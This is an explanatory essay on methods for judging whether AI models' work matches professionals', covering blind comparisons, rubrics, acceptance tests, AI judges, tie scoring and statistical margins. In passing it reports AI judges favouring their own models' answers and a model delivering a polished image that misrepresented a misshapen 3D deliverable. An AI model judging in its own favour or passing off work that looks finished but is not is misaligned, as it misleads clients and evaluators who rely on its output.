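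A model works as well as an accountant if it meets the same standard at least as often. If accountants meet the standard 40% of the time and the model meets it 45% of the time, the model has done better. Its 55% failure rate doesn't show that it can't do an accountant's work, because accountants fail more often. METR held models and humans to the same standard in its programming study by having the maintainers review human repairs as well.

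A client, however, needs correct accounts, and most firms don't rely on one accountant working alone. If an accountant gets 10% of entries wrong and a reviewer catches four out of five of her mistakes, 2% of entries reach the client with an error. A model that replaces only the accountant can also get 10% of entries wrong without leaving the client worse off, as long as the reviewer catches the same share of its mistakes. A model that replaces both people has to match their combined error rate of 2%.

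Using a second model as the reviewer may not solve this, because different models sometimes make the same mistake. In one of the benchmark's tasks, Benchek and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new tenant's lease as the company's total. People share misunderstandings too, but a thousand firms using one model might all misread the same lease in the same way, which is unlikely with a thousand bookkeepers.

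A very high standard also has a drawback. Suppose the owner of a small shop does the books herself and nobody checks them. If a model makes half as many mistakes as she does, refusing to let her use it until it is nearly perfect leaves her with worse accounts.

It also matters whether professionals fall short of the standard at work or only on the test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* distinguishes performance from competence, since someone who has an ability may still do badly on a test because of how it was given. Most accountants probably keep their clients' books better than the 12 accountants filled in Mercor's tables, because clients would likely notice work that poor. The experts' near-perfect answers suggest that the standard is achievable, and that the 12 accountants might have come much closer to it with more time and someone to check their work.

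A firm can therefore fairly demand near-perfect accounts from a model that will work unsupervised, even though few accountants could produce them alone in an afternoon. But it would be unfair to use that standard to judge whether the model is as good as an accountant. A firm considering both questions should put two thresholds on its claim sheet, one based on what its accountants score alone and the other on the error rate in the accounts its clients finally receive.

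## Judging the finished work

Suppose the firm that needs minutes has run its test. It has 200 sets of minutes from the model and 200 from its assistants, all of the same meetings, and somebody has to decide whether the model's are as good. There are four common ways of deciding:

- In a blind side-by-side comparison, an experienced secretary reads both versions, without knowing who wrote which, and picks the better one.
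- In rubric marking, someone checks each version against a list of requirements, such as a name and a date for every action.
- In an acceptance test, the finance director, or a stand-in, decides whether to use the minutes as they are.
- In an automatic check, a program confirms that the file opens, that the names match the attendance list and that no action lacks a date.

The same minutes can do well by one method and badly by another. Minutes that are well written but give the wrong deadline for the Leeds contract might win the side-by-side comparison, meet 19 of the 20 requirements in the rubric and pass the automatic check. A director who relied on that deadline would still be worse off than with no minutes at all.

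### Blind side-by-side comparison

Patwardhan and colleagues used this method for GDPval's 220 public tasks. They hired graders from the occupation each task came from, so lawyers graded legal work. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained the ranking. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human expert's work. Each model therefore received nine verdicts per task, or 1,980 in total. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

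Graders who compare whole pieces of work can respond to qualities that are hard to list, such as emphasis and tone. Each verdict also includes a human baseline, because graders compare the model's work with a person's.

The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. They admit that graders could sometimes have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognises a model's work may score it lower or higher as a result, so we can't tell whether this raised or lowered the models' scores overall.

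A preference also shows only which piece of work a grader thought was better, not whether either was usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a set of GPT-5's losing entries, the experts rated about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% or so unfit for use. They rated roughly half acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and thought GPT-5's work was better in 23% of cases, so about seven in ten of these losing entries were usable. A win can also mislead if the human's work was poor. In the Maasai translations, Gemini narrowly outscored a human translation that was itself largely unusable.

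### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by scoring each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0 if they pick opposite sides and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. Agreement between two human experts averaged 70.8%.

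Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so 70.8% agreement still leaves many cases where graders differ about which piece of work is better. Some of this disagreement is probably legitimate, since one lawyer may want a short memo and another a thorough one. Agreement was highest on the weaker models' work, which was easier to distinguish from the human's.

Averaging nearly 2,000 verdicts cancels out much of the disagreement due to individual taste, but not a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for neat slides.

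Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated judge, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and the judge beat that by about three quarters as much as a human grader did. It agreed less with people when the work came from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

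An agreement rate doesn't show which way a judge's mistakes go. If a judge errs about equally in both directions, a model's average score may be roughly right. Another judge with the same agreement rate could make nearly all its mistakes in the model's favour and badly inflate the score.

### Whether polish wins comparisons

The 2025 models did much better in some file formats than in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides. GPT-5's rates were 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design influenced the graders, and that models lost this advantage when they could only submit text.

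Patwardhan and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation. They say plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work, so the models may just have been worse at those jobs.

That can explain why both models did badly on plain text, but it explains less well why GPT-5 was 8 points ahead on text and Claude was 9 points ahead on Excel files, since both models faced the same tasks within each format. Claude may have been better at tasks that produce a spreadsheet. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude excelled on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude had the higher score overall.

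The instructions to inspect its own documents raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points, which also suggests that appearance matters. But they also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct and to cut unnecessary words, so some or all of the gain may have come from that.

Polish probably caused some of the preferences, but these figures don't show how many. A cleaner experiment would be to show graders the same content with and without its formatting and count how many verdicts change.

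Whether this is a flaw depends on the claim. Someone who pays for a slide deck wants one fit to show people, so its appearance is part of the job. But if the claim is that a model analyses a company as well as a consultant does, good slides shouldn't count in its favour, and they may distract a grader from a wrong number. One remedy is to judge analysis and presentation separately. For a benchmark called AA-Briefcase, the testing company Artificial Analysis marks each piece of work against a rubric, then compares it with a rival's, once for analysis and once for presentation. It uses AI judges for this, but human graders could follow the same procedure.

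### Marking against a rubric

Marking against a rubric is quicker than comparing two whole documents, and polish has less effect on the score. Anyone who disputes the score can see which items gained or lost marks. The method doesn't include a human baseline unless the tester marks people's work with the same rubric.

The rule for turning the criteria met into a score can matter as much as the quality of the work. Surge AI's GDP.pdf has 100 questions about long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per question. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives credit only when an answer meets all the criteria for its question. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass 0.95¹³, or 51%, of tasks with 13 criteria. On a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, the median task has 55 criteria. The same model would pass about 6% of tasks of that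 length, even though it is just as likely to meet each criterion.

Scoring work by the share of criteria it meets keeps a minor error from failing the whole piece, but a fatal error may then lower the score no more than a missing heading does.

A rubric also can't take marks off for errors its writers didn't think of. When Harvey's lawyers compared pairs of thorough documents, they named made-up facts as a main reason for preferring one over the other, and a list of what a document should contain won't necessarily catch these. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a fix in which one AI judge lists the statements that contradict the case files or have no basis in them, and a second judge checks each finding and can reject it. If a serious fabrication remains on the list, the whole task scores zero.

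The check compares the document only with the case files and doesn't examine citations of statutes or past cases, so a lawyer would still have to look those up.

### Whether a client would accept the work

On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's version.

One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The Center for AI Safety describes Claude Fable 5's ring as much better than anything earlier models had produced, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. Although the ring would easily have won a contest among AI models, the Center would not have accepted it as finished work.

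Acceptance is the most relevant standard for anyone who wants to use the work without redoing it, because one serious fault is enough to make an otherwise excellent piece unusable. For the same reason, it gives no credit for work that is nearly finished, though a real client might have asked for thinner prongs on a ring and been happy with the second version. Evaluators who play the client also have to guess which faults the client would have minded, since they won't use the work themselves.

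### Code that passes its tests

In programming, testers can compare an acceptance test directly with automatic checks, because open-source projects already have both. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench Verified runs two sets of tests on each repair. Tests that failed before the repair should now pass, showing that the fault is gone. Tests that passed before should still pass, showing that the repair hasn't broken anything they cover.

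These checks take little effort to run, produce the same result whoever runs them, and can't be swayed by a persuasive presentation of broken code. But they miss anything that nobody wrote a test for, such as whether another programmer could understand the code. They can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but valid repair may fail.

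METR has twice compared test results with the judgement of people who read the code.

| | METR's 2025 study | METR's 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two large projects | 95, from three projects |
| AI | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Human solutions | Over 500 lines changed on average | About 17 lines changed on average |
| Reviewers | METR's own staff | Four maintainers, not told who wrote what |
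| New tests required? | Yes | No, reviewers ignored missing tests |
| Result | 38% passed the tests, and none of the 15 reviewed was ready to use | Acceptance was 24 points below the test score |

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions, including four that had passed all the tests. None of those four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one got the main function wrong even though it had passed.

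The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring each of those four solutions up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took. So code that failed the acceptance test might still have saved a maintainer most of an hour, minus the time spent reading it. This is only an indication, because it is based on rough estimates for four solutions.

METR fixed several weaknesses of that study in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and gave a reason for each rejection: the repair didn't solve the problem, it broke something else, or the code was poor. They approved 68% of 47 human repairs that were already in use, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for their inconsistency. For example, a model with 34% of its repairs approved got an adjusted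 rate of 50%. On average, acceptance was 24 percentage points lower than the test score with this adjustment and 35 points lower without it.

The gap was 18 points for the scikit-learn project and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest repairs, so the larger gap may reflect one strict reviewer. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both figures are rough because the tasks in this benchmark don't vary much in length.

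The increase from none to about half between the two studies is not a reliable measure of progress, because the 2026 tasks were far smaller and the maintainers in that study overlooked missing tests. Missing tests alone would have been enough to reject all four of the passing solutions in 2025.

Automatic tests may measure what matters for a script that someone will run once and delete. But in a project that hundreds of people will work on for years, readable code is a large part of what a maintainer wants, even if some of the maintainers' standards are a matter of house style. The rejections also weren't all about style. METR thinks that better instructions would fix many of the faults, so the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions is a reason to distrust the scores as a measure of usable code, but a much weaker reason to think that models can't write it.

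The tests showed little sign of being too strict in this case. Maintainers reviewed a small set of repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 faults, and found a valid repair for only one fault. Careful screening of SWE-bench Verified probably helped, and other benchmarks may reject valid work more often.

Newer coding benchmarks try to combine the methods. FrontierCode 2.0 runs tests, has an AI judge apply a rubric, and gives no marks to code that fails any check a maintainer would require it to pass before accepting it. This covers more of what maintainers care about, if the AI judge applies the rubric as they would.

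### An AI judge that was too easily pleased

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the Remote Labor Index's evaluators with an AI agent. The agent opened the model's work and the professional's in the relevant software, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the model's. To set the agent's strictness, the Center adjusted a single threshold until the agent accepted about 3.3% of the work by four earlier systems, the same share that people had accepted.

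Then it gave the agent work by two newer models. Human evaluators had accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's projects (6.25%), and the agent accepted 43 (17.9%). For Claude Opus 4.8, human evaluators had accepted 20 (8.33%), and the agent accepted 45 (18.8%).

But the agent ranked the models well. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The statistic depends only on order, so a judge that gave every model three times its human score would still get a 1.

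A bathroom design shows how the agent could go wrong. The client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the bathroom and produce the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 instead made an attractive picture with an image generator. The 3D model it delivered was a misshapen, untextured block, so the picture didn't show the room the client would be getting.

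To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file, move around in it and compare the shapes with the picture. Models are still weak at using this kind of software, so the Center argues that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. This explanation is plausible, but the Center gives one example and doesn't say how many of the wrong acceptances had the same cause.

The way the Center set the threshold may also have contributed. People had rejected nearly 97% of the earlier systems' work, so a judge that rejected everything would have looked very accurate. Testing a judge on such work shows little about how it handles work that looks good but isn't. The newer models had also revised their work in response to an AI critic. If the critic and the judge detect the same faults, those revisions would leave only the faults the judge misses.

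An automated judge can therefore correctly identify the better of two models and still badly misestimate how often either one matches a professional. Testers who want to use one to estimate that rate have to check it against human judgments again whenever the models improve.

### GDPval-AA and the missing professional

GDPval-AA only compares models with one another. It shares its name and its 220 public tasks with GDPval, so headline writers may treat the two as one benchmark.

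For each comparison, Artificial Analysis labels two models' submissions A and B at random and gives them to one of three AI judges, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It then converts the wins and losses into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated *R* beats one rated *S* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400)).

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1,866, in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The company fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1,600. Under the rating formula, Opus 5.5 has about an 82% chance of winning a comparison between the two, if a tie counts as half a win.

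The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. The ratings could be exactly what they are now whether every model on the list did worse work than a professional or every model did better. So a rating of 1,866 can't show that a model works as well as humans, however far it is ahead of the other models.

An earlier version did have a human reference point. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article, Artificial Analysis set the human experts' work at about 1,000 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1,818. Taken literally, that gap would mean Fable 5's work beats an expert's 99% of the time. Including human work was a step towards a parity claim, but the judges were still AI models. In the Remote Labor Index experiment, such a judge could accept two to three times as much work as it should. To support a parity claim, human experts would have had to confirm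 the result on at least a sample of the tasks. Artificial Analysis has since moved the reference point to the DeepSeek model.

Using judges from three companies should reduce any favouritism towards one company's models. Artificial Analysis found little such bias when it checked a similar panel on Harvey's legal benchmark. A panel helps less with a weakness that all three judges share, such as trouble with 3D software.

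### What reports of human judging leave out

Testers check automated judges against human judgement, but readers often can't tell how good the human judgement was. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers, from leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, in which people judged longer texts written by machines. It checked the papers for 20 details that another team would need in order to understand or repeat the study.

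Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details, and none reported all of them. Nearly all (98%) named the qualities they had judged, and 77% gave the number of judges. Only about half described the judges' instructions. 46% reported how well the judges agreed, 29% reported the judges' pay, and 9% gave statistical measures such as confidence levels. None had used a power calculation to decide how many judgements they needed.

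The typical study had three judges and 170 pieces of text. Among papers that gave any background on the judges, 13% used their own authors as judges, who may recognise their system's output and would like it to do well.

Mei and colleagues counted a detail as reported if the paper mentioned it at all, so reporting is probably worse than their counts indicate. But not every detail applies to every study, and they would expect a good paper to report 15 or 16. A team may also have written excellent instructions without mentioning them. The review leaves out translation, programming and the benchmarks that companies publish. GDPval and METR's 2026 study both measured how inconsistent their judges were, so they disclose more about this weakness of human judging than most of these papers do.

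The gaps matter more as automated judges become more common. About half of the 284 papers used an automated judge, and researchers increasingly defend such judges by showing that the judges agree with people. That agreement is weak evidence if the human verdicts came from three students with vague instructions.

### Which method suits which claim

Most claims about professional work need more than one method, and the human work should go through the same judging as the model's.

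| Claim | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The model's work is as good as a professional's | Blind side-by-side comparison, with graders from the occupation | Graders who can guess the author; polish; a poor human rival |
| The analysis is as good, whatever it looks like | The same comparison, with content and presentation judged separately | Layout that gives away which version is which |
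| The work contains everything it should | Rubric written before anyone sees the output | Errors and inventions that no criterion covers; all-or-nothing scoring |
| A client could use the work as it stands | Acceptance decision by the client or someone in the same position | Strict or inconsistent judges; no credit for work that needs a small correction |
| The code runs and fixes the fault | Automatic tests | Tests that are too narrow or reject valid solutions |
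| A project would adopt the code | Automatic tests, then blind review by maintainers | Whether the model may revise its work after comments, as people do |
| One model is better than another | Automated judge, with people checking a sample | Favouritism towards the judge's own family of models |
| A new model has reached the human level | Human judges | An automated judge whose strictness was set on older models |

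## Working out whether the difference matters

Once the judges have assessed the minutes, the firm has several hundred verdicts. It has to turn them into one score for the model and one for the assistants, then decide whether the gap between the two is big enough to matter.

### Who gets the ties

Judges who compare two pieces of work can often call a tie, and the score depends on how the tester counts ties. In the February 2026 GDPval results that Brand and Burnham give, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest setting won 50% and tied 21%. The table shows three ways to score these results, along with the score that a model equal to the professionals would get at the same tie rate.

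| | GPT-5.2 Pro | An equal at 14% ties | GPT-5.2, highest setting | An equal at 21% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 60% | 43% | 50% | 39.5% |
| Wins plus ties | 74% | 57% | 71% | 60.5% |
| Ties split evenly | 67% | 50% | 60.5% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 Pro is 10 points ahead of the other model if only wins count, but only 3 points ahead if ties count too.

The "equal" columns come from assuming that two workers are equally good and that a share *t* of their comparisons end in a tie. Each wins half of the remaining comparisons, or (1 − *t*)/2. Adding the ties gives (1 − *t*)/2 + *t*, or (1 + *t*)/2. So if there are any ties, a score of 50% on wins plus ties is below parity.

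A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues calls 50% the "parity line" and gives the top score as roughly 74% wins plus ties. But a model with 30% wins, 30% ties and 40% losses would score 60% on that measure, above the line, although it loses more often than it wins. The simplest check is whether wins outnumber losses. Both February models were above true parity, by 17 and 10.5 points, whichever row of the table we use.

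That check needs the tie rate, which companies don't always publish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives only the combined rate of wins and ties, which was 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost the other 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless ties exceeded 69.8%, which is very unlikely. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more than it won if ties exceeded 34.6%, which is well above the tie rates in February but not impossible.

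Wins plus ties is still a sensible measure of how often a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham prefer it because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work, so even an excellent model couldn't win every time.

The choice also affects economic estimates. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits a model with a GDPval task's full dollar value for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss. If every task were worth $100, GPT-5.2's average credit at its highest setting would be $71 per task, but $50 if only wins counted. Full credit for a tie is reasonable here, since the client would get work as good as the professional's. Giving no credit for a loss is probably too harsh, because many of GPT-5's losing entries were usable.

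### "No significant difference"

Microsoft's 2018 translation study defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. A tester can meet this definition simply by running a very small test. Suppose human assistants write 18 acceptable sets of minutes out of 20 and a model writes 14. The model is 20 percentage points behind, but with so few meetings the difference isn't statistically significant, so the model would have reached parity under Microsoft's definition.

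Microsoft had far more ratings than that, so this wasn't the main weakness of its study. But the mistake is common enough that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against it. A non-significant result may mean that two methods perform equally well, or that the test was too small to tell them apart.

### Setting a margin

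To support a claim that a model is as good as people, the tester has to rule out that it is worse by an amount that matters. Regulators use a *non-inferiority test* for this in drug trials. Before the test, the tester sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall that would still count as "as good". The results then give a 95% interval, a range of differences between the model and people that fit the results reasonably well, given the role of chance. The model passes only if no difference in that range puts it behind people by the margin or more.

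The firm's claim sheet allows a shortfall of 5 points. Suppose 90% of the assistants' 200 sets of minutes are acceptable and 88% of the model's 200. If we treat the two sets as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.88 × 0.12/200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The observed difference is −2 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either way, so it runs from about −8 to +4. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes shortfalls of 6 to 8 points, so the claim fails.

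The model may still be within 5 points of the assistants, or even slightly better than them, and the firm needs more evidence to find out. If the observed gap stayed at 2 points, the interval would have to extend no more than 3 points either way for the model to pass, which would take about 835 sets of minutes from each side. Even with that many, a model that really is 2 points worse would fail about half the time, because chance would make the observed gap bigger than 2 points. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the firm would need about 1,700 sets from each side.

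The firm can check fewer meetings because the model and the assistants wrote up the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference in scores on each question when two models answer the same questions. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so the differences vary less. If the correlation between the assistants' results and the model's were 0.5, about 420 meetings would be enough instead of 835. Comparing results meeting by meeting helps much less if the assistants and the model fail on different meetings, which could happen if the assistants struggle with bad phone lines and the model with unexplained nicknames.

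The broad version of the claim sheet is far more expensive to test, because the firm would need a sample of this size for each kind of meeting.

The margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters, and it can decide the result. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested whether eight models reproduced a difference between homeowners' and renters' responses in an experiment on affordable housing. One model matched people with the study's margin of 0.20 points, set in advance. Two would have matched with a margin of 0.25, and none with 0.10. A tester who picked the margin after seeing these results could have picked one that gave the result they wanted.

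Readers may also need a different margin from the tester's. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, addresses this by giving the smallest margin its data support. For the firm's 200 meetings, that would be about 8 points. A firm that wants rough notes for internal use might accept that margin, but one that needs minutes of disciplinary hearings probably wouldn't.

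A large test can detect differences too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than in the other. The differences were at most 4.8 points, within the benchmark's 10-point margin, so *NOLLI* treats the two versions as equivalent in practice. Sceptics who call a model "significantly worse than humans" should likewise say how much worse it is.

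### Rare errors that cost the most

So far, each set of minutes has been either acceptable or not. But a misspelt name is a nuisance, while a wrong deadline for the Leeds contract could lose the firm a client. Suppose a minor error costs $50 to fix and a severe one costs $20,000.

| | Assistants | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 10% × $50 = $5 | 4% × $50 = $2 |
| Severe errors | 0.1% × $20,000 = $20 | 0.5% × $20,000 = $100 |
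| Expected cost per set of minutes | $25 | $102 |

The model makes less than half as many errors as the assistants, but its errors cost four times as much. It would do better on a test that counted acceptable minutes, but the firm would lose money by relying on that result. Which is better depends on the cost of a severe error. If a severe error cost less than $750, the model's errors would cost less overall.

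The firm would probably miss the difference in its test. A model that makes a severe error in 0.5% of meetings has about a 37% chance of making none in 200 meetings, and a 22% chance of making none in 300.

If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a severe error, the upper limit is 1%. A model with a 1% error rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of making no severe errors in those trials. If each severe error costs $20,000, that rate would cost $200 per set of minutes.

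The model in the table would cost no more than the assistants only if its severe error rate were about 0.115% or less. To show that, the firm would need about 2,600 sets of minutes with no severe errors. Few firms will run a test that large, so most may have to look for severe errors more directly, by choosing meetings where one is likely or by having someone check every date and sum.

In GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries catastrophic. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and catastrophic entries make up at most about 2% of all its work. But the graders rated the severity of only GPT-5's failures, so there is no human rate to compare this with.

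How much harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes "silent" errors from "loud" ones. In a task about the movement of lithium ions, all five runs of the basic set-up failed silently, giving plausible but wrong results. In a task about depositing copper, two runs with stronger models crashed, a loud error that the agent could detect before trying again. Two systems with the same failure rate can therefore be very different to work with.

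### Twenty programs and nine expert teams

An average can also hide how much a model's work varies from one attempt to the next. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues measured this variation in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), using a 2016 statistics competition. Entrants had to write one program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets and put a 95% interval around each estimate. They got a description of the datasets but couldn't see them.

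The task is hard because nobody assigned the treatments at random. For example, a drug given mainly to the sickest patients may look harmful in a simple comparison. The organisers took 58 background variables from a real study of pregnancies and simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects.

Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and collected 20 independent programs. They compared these with nine entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians.

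Three of the 20 programs didn't run, five made extreme errors, and four others did poorly. The remaining eight produced estimates about as accurate as those of mid-ranked experts, but their intervals were wider than most of the experts' and missed the true effect more often. None of the 20 matched the best entries from 2016.

Typical errors varied far more among the model's programs than among the experts'. Perrett and colleagues calculated each program's typical error by squaring its error on each dataset, averaging the squares and taking the square root. They measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which an effect of 0.8 counts as large. The standard deviation of the typical errors was 0.029 for the experts and 58 billion for the model's programs. The five worst programs had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,570, 112 billion and 219 billion.

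That last figure is a poor guide to what a user should expect, because two programs account for nearly all of it. Without them, the standard deviation is 709, which is still enormous. Squaring the errors also gives a few terrible results great weight. A single error of 19 trillion, with perfect estimates for the other 7,699 datasets, would produce the figure of 219 billion.

The program with a typical error of 3 may be the more dangerous one, because a user without much statistical training might believe its estimates, while anyone would question an estimate in the billions. Its estimates were 2.8 too low on average, so it was wrong in much the same way across most of the datasets. The true effect was usually around 0.7, according to the organisers' account of the competition, *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017). A user would therefore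 typically have seen a large negative effect when the true effect was moderate and positive.

### How far the competition result reaches

Perrett and colleagues tested one model on one task with one set of instructions. They set out to test OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that broad. Their result doesn't show that language models in general can't analyse data as well as experts.

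Many of the failures may be due to the instructions, which don't require entrants to test their programs. A statistician would be unlikely to submit a program without running it. Testing the programs on made-up data would probably have caught the three that didn't run and perhaps some of the extreme errors. The eight good programs all used a ready-made software package, while the five worst tried to code a statistical method from scratch and got it wrong.

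Perrett and colleagues reply that writing better instructions takes expertise, so whoever wrote them would deserve the credit for any improvement. They are right about an instruction to use a particular statistical package, which only a specialist would think of. But writing "run your program before you hand it in" takes no knowledge of statistics, and that instruction can be part of the scaffold for every task. They also argue that reliability is part of expertise, so a model that writes eight good programs out of 20 isn't an expert. This is convincing for anyone who would use the first program they got, but it matters less to a firm that can test several and discard the bad ones.

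The two spreads measure slightly different things. The model's is across 20 attempts by one system, while the experts' is across single entries from nine teams. Comparing them shows the risk a client takes in choosing a team or a program at random, but not how consistent any one expert would be over 20 attempts. The experts had also chosen to enter and presumably picked methods they trusted.

Dorie and colleagues list 15 entries in this part of the competition. Perrett and colleagues count nine as expert work and group the six simpler or older methods separately, which makes the experts look somewhat better, but they report that the human spread is small compared with the model's even with those six included. Dorie and colleagues found the intervals in all the original entries somewhat disappointing. In one expert entry, the intervals averaged about 6 standard deviations, too wide to be useful.

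People also vary a lot in studies without a known right answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) looks at whether footballers with darker skin get more red cards, a question that 29 teams of human analysts had studied using the same data. It found that 76% of the human analyses and 86% of those by AI agents concluded that darker-skinned players do, and that the human conclusions were more evenly spread in strength.

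In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), four models analysed three datasets. Separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis, even after an AI auditor had removed the faulty analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) traces disagreement among AI analysts largely to choices that human researchers also make.

Disagreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse than an expert. The evidence from the competition is stronger because the true effects were known and some of the model's programs gave estimates far from them.

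### More runs or more tasks

Since models vary from run to run, testers sometimes run one many times on a few tasks. This shows how reliably it does those tasks, but says little about how it would do on others. Miller explains why by splitting the uncertainty in a score into two parts. One comes from which tasks the tester happened to pick, and the other from chance variation when a model repeats the same task. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

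(*V*<sub>tasks</sub> + *V*<sub>runs</sub>/*K*) / *n*.

Running each task more times reduces only the second part, while adding tasks reduces both. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on a given task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which makes *V*<sub>tasks</sub> 1/12 and *V*<sub>runs</sub> 1/6. Even an unlimited number of runs per task would remove only two thirds of the variance.

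Suppose the tester in this example can run a model 80 times. The margin of error is about 11 points either way if she runs it once on each of 80 tasks, but about 30 points if she runs it 20 times on each of four tasks. This is why the perfect scores on Mercor's four accounting tasks were weak evidence about performance on a fifth task.

Perrett and colleagues' study has the same limitation in an extreme form, because its 154,000 analyses (20 programs on 7,700 datasets) all belong to a single task. On GDPval, each model's 1,980 verdicts cover only 220 tasks. A score near 50% therefore has a margin of error somewhere between about 2 points, if all the verdicts are independent, and nearly 7, if the nine verdicts on each task always agree.

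Tasks can also be related to each other. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent made the standard error about a third of what it should have been. The firm would make the same mistake if its 200 meetings came from ten teams and it treated meetings from the same team as independent.

Comparing repeated runs also won't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reanalyse data from an eye hospital. When it wrote its own analysis plan, all six runs in two of the three modes left out the same 184 of 5,978 eyes because they mishandled a cut-off value, so the runs agreed on the same wrong number.

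A tester with a fixed budget should usually spend most of it on more tasks and run each a few times. The exception is a firm that will use a model for one task over and over, such as filling in the same monthly form. It has little reason to test other tasks, and it needs many runs of that one to find out how often the model gets it wrong.

### When slightly worse is good enough

An employer might reasonably decide that a small shortfall doesn't matter. If a model can write up a meeting in two minutes for a few pence, the firm may not care that its minutes are 3 percentage points less likely to be acceptable than a person's. Most firms already accept such trade-offs when they hire a junior employee instead of a senior one.

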